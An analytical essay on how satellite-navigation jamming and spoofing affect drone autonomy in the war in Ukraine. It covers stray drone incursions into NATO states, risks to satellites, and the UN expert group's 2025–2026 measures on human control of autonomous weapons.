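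Better receivers can restore accuracy without added autonomy. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to upgraded satellite equipment. Such upgrades protect navigation rather than a command link, so they help weapons aimed at known coordinates more than drones used to hunt vehicles.

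### Decoys and camouflage

Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns. Bondar calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing problems for target recognition, because they confuse both software and human operators. In the same study, Bondar says AI can identify decoys that deceive the human eye. Both claims can be true if developers keep retraining the software on new decoys, as Bondar says they must, but the enemy can then change the decoys again.

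Even fairly good software can waste many attacks when decoys are common. Suppose an area contains ten real guns and 30 dummies, and the software recognizes 90% of the guns and rejects 70% of the dummies. It will classify 18 objects as guns, but nine of them will be dummies, so half of its attacks will hit dummies. Other sensors can help. An infrared camera, for example, can show whether a vehicle has recently run its engine, but a good one adds to the cost of an expendable drone.

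Decoys are a much stronger objection to software that chooses targets than to terminal guidance. With terminal guidance, a pilot has already looked at the object and may know from other reconnaissance whether it is real. If the pilot mistakes a decoy for a real target, the tracking software only steers the weapon to the object the pilot chose.

Decoys will not necessarily stop an army from using software that selects targets, either. A commander with thousands of cheap drones may accept that half of them hit dummies. Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is far more serious, and buying more drones does not solve that problem.

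### Russian drones that reportedly choose their own targets

The strongest evidence that losing communication links leads to full autonomy comes from the V2U, a Russian attack drone. It has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or over 100 with a petrol engine. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but carried a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. CSIS's 2026 report concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

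Without a modem, nobody could steer the drone or call it back. But a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no modem either, so evidence that this one chose its own target has to come from the recognition software and the drones' behaviour. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, however, so a human may have been able to intervene in the May attack.

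On 2 December 2026, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that jamming over Kyiv was forcing Russian drones to select targets with their onboard systems, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). According to InternetUA, he told the Financial Times that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep searching "while it has fuel", and that another makes it strike anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports his view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them.

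If Beskrestnov is right, jamming activates a mode in which software selects the target, as the link-loss argument describes. But all three accounts of what the drones do under jamming come from him. The December issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* offers some support from other researchers, who found that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100.

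Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia was using Kyiv to test and calibrate AI guidance when it sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in daylight within 48 hours. If he is right, jamming over Kyiv is only part of the reason Russia wants the technology, because it also wants it for future attacks.

### Short-range and long-range weapons

The evidence suggests that jamming has pushed short-range drones only part of the way towards autonomy. It has helped to spread terminal guidance, but pilots still choose the targets, and many keep control by cable until the end of the flight. A pilot who can see the target from outside the jammed zone gains little by letting software choose instead. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, notes that pilots still fly Ukrainian drones to the target, and considers full autonomy hardly desirable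 militarily. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Long-range attacks on fixed targets need even less autonomy in target selection, because humans can approve a target such as a refinery hours before the drone arrives. Bondar describes mission plans for Ukraine's Lyutyi drone that run to 15 or 20 pages and set out the attack minute by minute. The drones must cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border, so they have a strong need for visual navigation. As of 2025, however, a human still flew most of the Lyutyi's final approach, sometimes more than 1,250 kilometres from the launch site.

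Human control is hardest to maintain when the target is moving and far away. If a drone flying at 180 km/h loses its link 100 kilometres from a truck, it needs 33 minutes to cover that distance, and at 50 km/h the truck can travel almost 28 kilometres in that time. The drone can no longer find the truck from the pilot's earlier choice of target, and no cable now in use reaches that far. The crew must restore the link, give up the attack or let software look for a target. The reports on the V2U and on the drones over Kyiv suggest that Russia has begun to let software look for targets, while the Ukrainian systems described here mostly still rely on a human to pick them.

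## Accidents, escalation and attacks on satellites

Interference with a drone's navigation receiver can make the drone lose its position and cross a border without its crew intending it. The government on the other side sees an armed aircraft of uncertain origin and may have only minutes to decide what to do. If it mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, the result will be an international crisis.

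The first part of this sequence is now common. In 2025 and 2026, dozens of drones strayed from the war in Ukraine into Poland, Finland and the Baltic states. NATO aircraft shot some down and Russia made threats, but no government struck back at the country that had launched them. As far as is known, people had planned these drones' routes in advance, so the incidents are evidence about failed navigation rather than software that selects targets.

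### Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states

The best-established case is in Finland. According to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026), Finnish police and border guards found that satellite navigation interference, combined with wind, diverted four Ukrainian military drones in March and April. *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* states that all four carried explosives and that Finland was not their target.

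A drone uses satellite fixes to measure how far the wind has carried it. Without them, a steady crosswind of 10 m/s pushes the drone 36 kilometres off course in an hour, and a cheap inertial unit may correct little of that drift.

The causes of incidents elsewhere are less certain. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 entries on 12 days and six drones that fell on Estonian territory. One hit a power plant chimney. Ukraine used thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in the same period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% are known to have strayed into Estonia. Estonian radars may have missed some, because they detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

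Herem listed programming mistakes, technical faults and Russian electronic and physical air defences as possible causes. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states that night, and that one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

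DW reports that Latvia is exposed to stray drones because the route from Ukraine to two large Russian oil facilities runs along its eastern border. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones entered from Russia and hit an empty oil store in the town of Rēzekne. Latvian police said the drones had veered off course. Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Kyiv Post's *Latvian PM Quits Days After Defense Minister Resigned Over Stray Ukrainian Drones*.

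After a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May, Ukraine went further and accused Russia of taking control of this drone and others and redirecting them towards NATO members (Gayle and Schultz (2026), *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace*). A much simpler explanation is that jamming meant to protect a refinery sent the drones off course. The Texas experiments showed that dictating a drone's path is far harder than disrupting its navigation. A spoofer could still push drones roughly westwards without controlling their exact path, so the accusation is possible, but the Finnish finding does not establish it.

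| Incident | Established | Alleged or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, March and April 2026 | Interference and wind diverted four Ukrainian drones | That Russia meant to send drones into NATO countries |
| Latvia, 7 May 2026 | Two Ukrainian drones left their route and hit an oil store | That Russian electronic warfare diverted them |
| Estonia, 19 May 2026 | A Romanian F-16 shot down a Ukrainian drone | That Russia had taken control of it |
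| Latvia, 14 August 2026 | NATO jets shot down a drone | That Russian electronic warfare brought it there |
| Estonia, 11 November 2026 | A drone arrived over Lithuania and Latvia | The cause |

Officials sometimes name a cause very early. Estonia's forces reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing on the day of the May incident, according to The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026). In August, Latvia's defence ministry attributed the intrusion to "Russian electromagnetic warfare" on the day of the shoot-down, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace*, when NATO had only just opened its investigation, according to CNA's *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace* (2026). Jamming in the area makes the explanation likely but does not show that jamming caused a particular drone to turn.

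### Russian drones over Poland

Poland had to judge the intentions of a hostile state when 23 of several hundred Russian drones flying towards it crossed the border on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Some went 300 kilometres into the country. Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* reports that a Polish general later said some of the drones had carried explosives, correcting the early impression that they were harmless.

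Russia's Defence Ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland, while the chief of Belarus's general staff said that jamming had sent the drones off course and that Belarus had warned Poland (Michigan Public, 2025). Close allies also disagreed about what had happened. President Trump said the incident "may have been a mistake", but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected this (Brussels Signal, *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a 'possible accident'*, 2025).

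The technical evidence is ambiguous. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* reports that many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that probably have basic antennas and are easy to jam or spoof. Experts quoted by Newsday (2025) still thought it highly possible that the incursion was deliberate, though one said this was hard to establish "without hard evidence".

The number of drones is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because one jammer could misdirect 20 drones at once. If 400 flew that night and each independently had a 1% chance of straying into Poland, four would cross on average, and the chance of 23 or more would be below one in a billion. That calculation fails if jamming sent many of them off course together. The routes stored in the wreckage would be better evidence, since a programmed turning point inside Poland would be hard to explain as an accident.

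NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" regardless of Russia's intentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. This let the alliance condemn the risk Russia had taken without first proving that the incursion was deliberate.

### How governments responded

Defenders often don't know what has entered their airspace. A Finnish fighter pilot mistook a Ukrainian Chaika decoy for a Liutyi strike drone because the two look alike in flight, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026). Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026) reports that Latvia sent an interceptor drone after an intruder on 27 November 2026. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not identify where the intruder had come from or whether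 anyone had destroyed it.

Even accidents with few casualties can have large political effects. Latvia's defence minister lost his post over the handling of stray drones, his party left the coalition, and the prime minister resigned in May 2026.

Russia treats the incidents as evidence of complicity. After the May shoot-down, its foreign intelligence service claimed without evidence that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states, and threatened "just retribution", according to Newsday (2026). *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (Nikolaev, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti, reports a Russian envoy's claim that Estonia offers its airspace for attacks. This suspicion creates a second risk of error, because a drone that strays through Estonia and then reaches a Russian port may appear on Russian radar to have started in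 Estonia.

These incidents have stayed contained because Ukraine apologised to Finland and Estonia, the countries affected support its defence, and most of the drones hit nothing. A weapon from a rival state that killed many people would put much more pressure on the government of the country it struck.

### Who is responsible for a diverted weapon

Jamming does not automatically relieve the launching state of responsibility. A state's armed forces act on its behalf, and entering another country's airspace without permission violates that country's sovereignty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility excuse a breach caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, but not if the state accepted the risk. In early 2026 Ukraine might have argued that it had not foreseen such large diversions. That argument is harder to make after 39 entries into Estonia,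 whose government has asked Ukraine to plan routes as far from NATO territory as possible.

A state may ordinarily use jamming and other electronic means to stop an attack on its own territory, although it should take account of foreseeable danger to its neighbours. If it deliberately steers an incoming drone into another country, it becomes responsible for that strike, even though somebody else built and launched the drone. This is hard to prove, because wreckage rarely preserves a record of the false signals.

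Whether the victim may use force in self-defence is a separate question. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait. The court observed that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and it did not accept that the United States had suffered an armed attack by Iran. The reasoning is contested, but it suggests that a stray drone gives weak grounds for retaliation, while shooting it down over the victim's own territory raises far fewer objections.

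Individuals may also face investigation. Finnish police examined whether anyone had committed a crime of creating serious danger in connection with the drones. Prosecutors would have to link a particular person's decision to a failure hundreds of kilometres from the launch site.

### Scharre on operational risk

Autonomous weapons could make such accidents larger. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not anticipate, and that testing cannot cover every situation or everything an enemy might do. The danger therefore depends on both how often a weapon fails and how much damage it can do before a human regains control.

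A simple formula captures the second part:

*D* = *nrt*

where

- *D* is the number of wrongful attacks;
- *n* is the number of weapons with the same fault;
- *r* is the number of wrongful attacks each makes per hour;
- *t* is the time in hours before somebody stops them.

If one weapon makes two wrongful attacks an hour and its operator stops it after half an hour, *D* is one. Fifty such weapons operating for two hours would make 200 wrongful attacks if they had enough ammunition. Fifty one-way attack drones could make at most 50, because each can hit only once.

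Losing the command link matters so much in Scharre's argument because the link keeps *t* short. An enemy who corrupts the weapons' data and jams their links can cause an error and prevent its correction. Scharre calls the worst outcome mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side. He favours combining people and automation, with a human as a fail-safe, over relying on either alone.

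### Altmann and Sauer on opposing swarms

The next risk comes from weapons that may all be working as designed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) starts with speed. A weapon that does not wait for an operator can react sooner, so each side has a reason to remove the human delay. If two swarms face each other at close range during a crisis, a swarm that waits to confirm an attack may lose many of its drones, so its software has to evade or shoot back within a fraction of a second.

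A false sign of attack could then start real fighting. Altmann and Sauer's examples are a simple malfunction, an unexpected manoeuvre and sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket flame. Each swarm's response could trigger more fire from the other. Neither side can rehearse this exchange beforehand, because that would require the enemy's software. Spoofing could also start fighting, since a swarm with a false position might cross a boundary and the other side's software might treat the crossing as hostile.

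They compare this with trading algorithms. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. During the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automatic circuit breakers stopped the trading. Exchanges can impose such a pause because they have authority over all the traders, but nobody has comparable authority over two hostile armies. During the Cold War, the people who checked false warnings of nuclear attack acted as the circuit breaker, and they usually had at least ten minutes to do so.

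The argument is logically sound but relies on analogies. No one has documented two autonomous forces escalating a crisis in this way, and, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, the argument applies only where both sides have such weapons. The Baltic incidents unfolded over minutes or hours, and people decided whether to fire.

People also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and in 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176. Fear of an incoming attack contributed to both. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine feels no fear or stress and has no instinct to preserve itself, so its designers could make it wait before returning fire. Losing an uncrewed aircraft may also create less pressure to retaliate. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019,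 President Trump called off a planned strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate.

This reply is convincing when a commander can accept losing the machine. It is much weaker when waiting could mean losing a whole swarm or endangering a crewed ship, because the military then has a strong reason to program a fast response. Autonomous weapons can be programmed either to wait or to respond quickly, and an opponent cannot easily tell which.

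### Why satellites become targets

A satellite network can support thousands of weapons, so an enemy may prefer to attack the network rather than each weapon. The best target depends on the network's design. A geostationary satellite may have no immediate replacement, but destroying 100 of SpaceX's satellites would remove less than 1% of its network. The company's ground stations, software and user accounts are more promising targets, as the KA-SAT attack showed for another operator.

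| Method | Can the victim recover? | Effects on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming receivers on the ground | Usually as soon as the jamming stops | Ships, aircraft and phones in range may lose service too |
| Jamming a satellite's receiver | Usually as soon as the jamming stops | Customers who share the channel may lose service, even in other countries |
| Cyberattack | In hours if the fault is in an account; much longer if equipment needs replacing | Can spread to every customer with the same equipment |
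| Physical destruction | Only by using or launching another satellite | Permanent loss of that satellite's service, and debris that endangers others |

Reversible attacks can still cause lasting harm. Jamming leaves the satellite intact, but a drone may crash before the signal returns.

Physically destroying a satellite is the most indiscriminate way to attack it, because the debris can hit other spacecraft. At a relative speed of 10 km/s, a one-gram fragment has 50 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a one-tonne car at 36 km/h. When Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites in a test in November 2021, it created more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

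### When a commercial satellite is a lawful target

Space law leaves much of this to the general law of war. Simonen (2026) explains in *Use of Armed Force in Outer Space* that the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not all weapons, and that it requires states to follow international law in space, including the UN Charter.

Under the main test, set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a satellite is a military objective if its use makes an "effective contribution to military action" and disabling it would bring a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Private ownership does not protect it. A satellite that carries video from attack drones can meet the first condition even if most of its customers are civilians.

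The second condition is harder to meet for one satellite in a large network. By the earlier calculation, a Starlink satellite is within reach of a given place only about 0.5% of the time, and others take over when it leaves, so destroying it would bring little advantage. The attacker must also weigh that advantage against the expected civilian harm and take feasible precautions. If jamming a few terminals near the front would achieve the same result, shooting down a satellite is very hard to justify.

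Jamming may not count as an "attack", because the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence". Simonen's *Targeting a Satellite* (2026), a companion paper on electronic warfare, uses this definition to test the protocol's limits. A brief loss of internet service involves no obvious violence, but interference that foreseeably makes an aircraft crash has violent effects, even though the jammer emits only radio waves. Where jamming falls short of an attack, the rule requiring armed forces to weigh civilian harm against military advantage may not formally apply, but they must still take constant care to spare civilians.

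Attacking a satellite can also draw another country into a war, even if the satellite is a lawful target. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, so the United States is responsible for SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Russia might argue that a Starlink satellite contributes to Ukraine's military operations, but the United States could treat its destruction as a use of force against itself.

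Russia has said that it might attack such satellites. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike". He was referring to commercial satellites that the United States and its allies used in the war. The White House said it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure.

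Vorontsov's statement goes further than the law. "Quasi-civilian" is not a legal category, and retaliation alone does not make a civilian object a lawful target. The threat is also hard to reconcile with Russia's own diplomacy. Simonen recounts that in 2008 and 2014 Russia and China proposed a treaty to prohibit the threat or use of force against objects in space.

GPS satellites also carry sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, which the US National Nuclear Security Administration supplies. Jamming GPS receivers near a battlefield leaves these sensors working, but destroying the satellites to stop guided weapons would remove part of the system American leaders use to learn whether and where a nuclear weapon has exploded. They might interpret the loss as preparation for a nuclear attack.

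## What current and proposed rules assume about links and positioning

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, and from 2024 to 2026 the GGE drafted more specific measures in its rolling text. Several of these provide that states should limit where and for how long a weapon can act, or ensure that someone or something can switch it off. An enemy who corrupts the weapon's position data or cuts its command link can defeat some of these measures even if the state using the weapon has followed them.

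### The December 2025 measures

In the version that the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep autonomous weapons within international law, and states should ensure it through a list of measures. The table shows what the main measures and a separate one on modified weapons depend on. The last column shows what became of each in the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026. That column relies mainly on *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in which the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 compared the adopted report with a June draft.

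| Measure | What it depends on | How it can fail | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human in the chain of command assesses the legal obligations | Information that is still correct when the weapon attacks | Jamming keeps new orders from reaching the weapon | Human judgement kept, in different words |
| Limits on types of target | Intact recognition software and target profile | Tampering or decoys | Probably kept |
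| Limits on area | A trustworthy position | Spoofing or inertial drift | Probably kept |
| Limits on duration | A trustworthy clock | False satellite time | Probably kept |
| Limits on the number of engagements | A counter on each weapon, or a link between weapons that share one limit | Jamming between the weapons | Dropped |
| No significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention | Intact software and genuine orders | Tampering or forged orders | Reportedly dropped, but the evidence conflicts |
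| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | A command link, or a timer or other trigger on board | Jamming or a fault in the mechanism | Probably kept |
| Use only against military objects | Recognition software that tells military objects from civilian ones | Misidentification | Dropped before the final session |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Control of updates and a record of installed versions | An unrecorded or unauthorized update | Dropped |

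The limit on engagements is easy to apply to one weapon but harder to apply to a group. Suppose ten reusable drones are allowed five attacks in total. If jamming stops them from sharing a count and each applies the limit of five to itself, they could make 50. The crew can avoid this by allowing five of the drones one attack each and the others none, but then the drone that finds a target might not be allowed to attack it.

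### Time limits and deactivation

A weapon can enforce a limit on duration with an onboard quartz clock, which an enemy cannot jam. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by perhaps 20 parts in a million, or about 0.14 seconds over a two-hour mission. The limit becomes vulnerable if the software takes the time from the satellite receiver instead. If a spoofer sets that time back by an hour during the flight, a weapon with a two-hour limit will search for three hours. A separate clock that nothing can reset after launch removes this weakness.

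A time limit also sets a rough limit on the area a drone can attack. A drone flying at 180 km/h in still air covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes, so with a ten-minute limit it cannot attack anything more than 30 kilometres from where it was when the timer started, regardless of the position its receiver gives.

The December text accepts two approaches to deactivation, joined by "and/or". Either somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, which normally requires a link, or the weapon carries a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The protection differs because a commander with a working link can cancel an attack when a ceasefire begins, while a timer runs until its preset moment whatever happens. If a ceasefire starts ten minutes into a two-hour timer, the weapon can go on attacking for another 110 minutes.

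A weapon that disables itself after, say, two minutes without a genuine signal from its crew comes closest to guaranteed control, but jamming that signal can then disable it. The December wording allows a state to avoid this problem by choosing the two-hour timer.

The CCW has set much firmer standards for onboard mechanisms before. Under its 1996 protocol on mines, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The rolling text contains no such figures. According to the United Nations transcript, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argued to the GGE for keeping the text's measures on the grounds that they were already loose. It said that they set no precise maximum for area or time and that some only require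 that a user "can" do something, so states could not weaken them further without making them meaningless.

### A permitted area in the wrong place

Suppose a crew confines a weapon to a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, and a spoofer shifts the weapon's computed position by 5 kilometres. The weapon's own boundary check still passes, but on the ground it searches a circle of the same size whose centre is 5 kilometres away from the approved one. The area that the two circles share is

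*A* = 2*R*² arccos(*d*/2*R*) − (*d*/2)√(4*R*² − *d*²)

where

- *R* is the radius of both circles, here 10 kilometres;
- *d* is the distance between their centres, here 5 kilometres;
- the arccosine is in radians.

The two circles overlap by 2 × 100 × 1.318 − 2.5 × 19.36, or about 215 square kilometres. The weapon searches 314 square kilometres, so about 99 square kilometres, or 31% of the search area, lie outside the permitted circle.

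The same shift puts a larger share of the searched area outside the permitted area when the limit is stricter. With a radius of 20 kilometres, 16% of the searched area would lie outside. With 5 kilometres it would be 61%, and with 2.5 kilometres the permitted and searched circles would not overlap at all. A state that draws a tight boundary to protect civilians therefore needs more accurate navigation than one that draws a loose one.

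The 31% is a share of the area and does not give the chance of a wrongful attack. That chance depends on what the weapon finds in the extra 99 square kilometres, which a spoofer can influence if it can control the direction of the shift. The weapon also leaves 99 square kilometres of approved ground unsearched, which may matter more to the spoofer because its own vehicles may be there.

A crew can allow for positioning errors by programming a smaller circle. If the computed position is never wrong by more than 1 kilometre, a programmed radius of 9 kilometres keeps the weapon within 10 kilometres of the centre, but gives up 19% of the area. Allowing for errors of up to 5 kilometres would require a radius of 5 kilometres and give up 75%. This method only works if the crew knows the greatest possible error, and successful spoofing makes the weapon's estimate of that error too low.

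The December text calls for a "defined perimeter", but does not require the weapon to stay within it under interference. A state could therefore argue that it had followed the measure by programming the correct perimeter, even if interference caused the weapon to search elsewhere.

### Changing the mission after launch

The measure on mission parameters covers a weapon that changes its own task, for example because its software keeps learning during the flight, but not an enemy who changes the task from outside. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty described the draft's version on 1 September as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. A human intruder who sends a forged order would also meet that condition, and the December text does not mention authentication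 of orders or software.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorized. On this reading, a weapon that loses satellite signals may switch to camera matching without further human approval. That seems sensible, but camera matching may be less accurate, and the crew should allow for this when it sets those parameters.

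### Legal review of updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under the December text, states were also to review any modification to an existing weapon that significantly changed how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects.

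A correction to the maintenance software clearly needs no legal review, while a retrained recognition model clearly does, because it changes what the weapon will attack. Navigation updates are harder to classify. Suppose an update lets a drone continue its search for ten minutes after losing satellite signals, instead of five. With the accelerometer from the first section, the likely position error at the end of the search grows from 450 metres to 1.8 kilometres. The update therefore changes the weapon's expected effects, even though the recognition software stays the same.

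The GGE discussed how large a change should be before it requires a review. Britain preferred "material impact" as the threshold because it considered the term more familiar to the lawyers who conduct reviews. Ukraine, whose forces depend heavily on drone software, wanted to keep the paragraph and called it an important safeguard against misuse, according to the United Nations transcript. It also disagreed that reviews matter only for parties to Additional Protocol I, since some states outside the protocol have effective procedures and some parties have none.

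한겨레21 reports that the GGE dropped the paragraph on modifications from its final report. The paragraph on legal reviews in general remained, although Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, stated that each country would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Parties to the protocol must still review new weapons, and under the ICRC's guidance, a weapon whose function has changed needs a new review. A state that disagrees with that guidance can now point out that the GGE considered an explicit rule on modifications and left it out.

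The final characterization of autonomous weapons may also widen the duty to review weapons under Article 36. It covers components that operate together and depends on what the combination can do. Sari suggests in EJIL: Talk! that equipment that only might feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting, such as a sensor network or a program that analyses its data, could therefore need a review. Sari adds that it is unclear whether states intended this. If they did, lawyers would have to follow updates to many systems that people don't usually think of as weapons.

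### Cybersecurity in 2019 and 2025

The CCW's member states had addressed interference more directly in 2019, when they endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of these, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". They should also consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining the weapons.

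The December 2025 text has no clause on cybersecurity. The closest measure, on testing, calls for realistic simulations of a weapon's use in operational environments. A conscientious state would include jamming and spoofing in these simulations, but testers can show that a drone flies well under jamming without checking whether its update server is secure.

The omission does not cancel the 2019 principle, which was already weak because it only requires states to consider safeguards, not adopt them. But it matters to anyone drafting an agreement from the newer text, which limits a weapon's area and duration but leaves states free to ignore the security of the position and time on which those limits depend. Other parts of the 2019 principle are also weaker in the newer text. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia told the GGE on 3 September that it would have liked the draft to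 address the transfer and possible diversion of autonomous weapons.

### What the September 2026 report kept

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists two drafts of the final report, dated 7 July and 3 September. The second dropped a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

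More deletions followed in the last day and a half. By 한겨레21's account, the adopted report also lacks

- the ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires;
- the limit on the number of engagements;
- the measure on changes to target or mission parameters;
- the review of modified weapons;
- the requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

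The evidence conflicts on whether the mission parameters stayed in the text. Hours before the adoption, Turkey was still describing how it understood paragraph 36D, which dealt with them. Either delegates removed the paragraph that evening, or the magazine did not count a version that survived.

The ban on unpredictable effects would have directly affected the use of satellite navigation. If a commander knows that spoofing is common in an area and the weapon cannot detect it, the commander may be unable to say where the weapon will search. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, not an ability to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objections and fully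 reflected existing law.

The American argument is partly correct, because Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, and deleting a sentence from a GGE report does not change that. But the argument does not apply to the limit on engagements or the traceability requirement, because neither simply repeats an existing rule.

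Losing traceability makes it harder to investigate interference. A delegate from the University of Nottingham had defined it as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. After a wrongful attack, such a record could show that the receiver had reported a false position. Russia, India and Israel thought such terms were unclear. Keeping a record would also be difficult for a one-way drone, because the impact destroys its memory and any data it has not already sent home over a link.

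A good deal of the draft remained after the deletions. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption that the report characterizes autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them and requires "control and human judgment", with measures to put this into practice. He said it also contains measures on responsibility and on understanding a weapon's expected effects. The limits on area and duration and the measure on deactivation probably survived too, because they were in the draft that Docherty described three days before the adoption and 한겨레21 does not list them among the deletions.

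At the same meeting, Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that the result was well below its expectations. It still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

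### Must a human stay in contact?

The disagreement over human control partly concerns the command link. One amendment discussed in September, apparently Ireland's, would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. In practice, a drone beyond its crew's sight would need either a working link for the whole flight or programming that ends the attack if the link is lost.

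Singapore called constant human control impossible in practice. It gave the example of an air defence weapon that has only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The example supports the claim well for air defence, but less well for a drone that searches for two hours.

States also disagreed about the order of the words. Israel objected to "human judgment and control" because some readers might take it to mean continuous human supervision. It argued that people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan its mission and switch it on. Greece preferred the older phrase, but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated that the final wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control in every phase of use.

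The ICRC told the GGE that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Canada thought that control could be direct or indirect and could take place before or during an attack. Turkey's view that control need not be constant therefore has some support.

The sides differ more over what must replace the link. The ICRC regards the limits on targets, area and time as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada saw them as measures that depend on the circumstances, not as existing obligations that a state must meet all at once. Russia goes further and sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide its forms and methods. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war causes.

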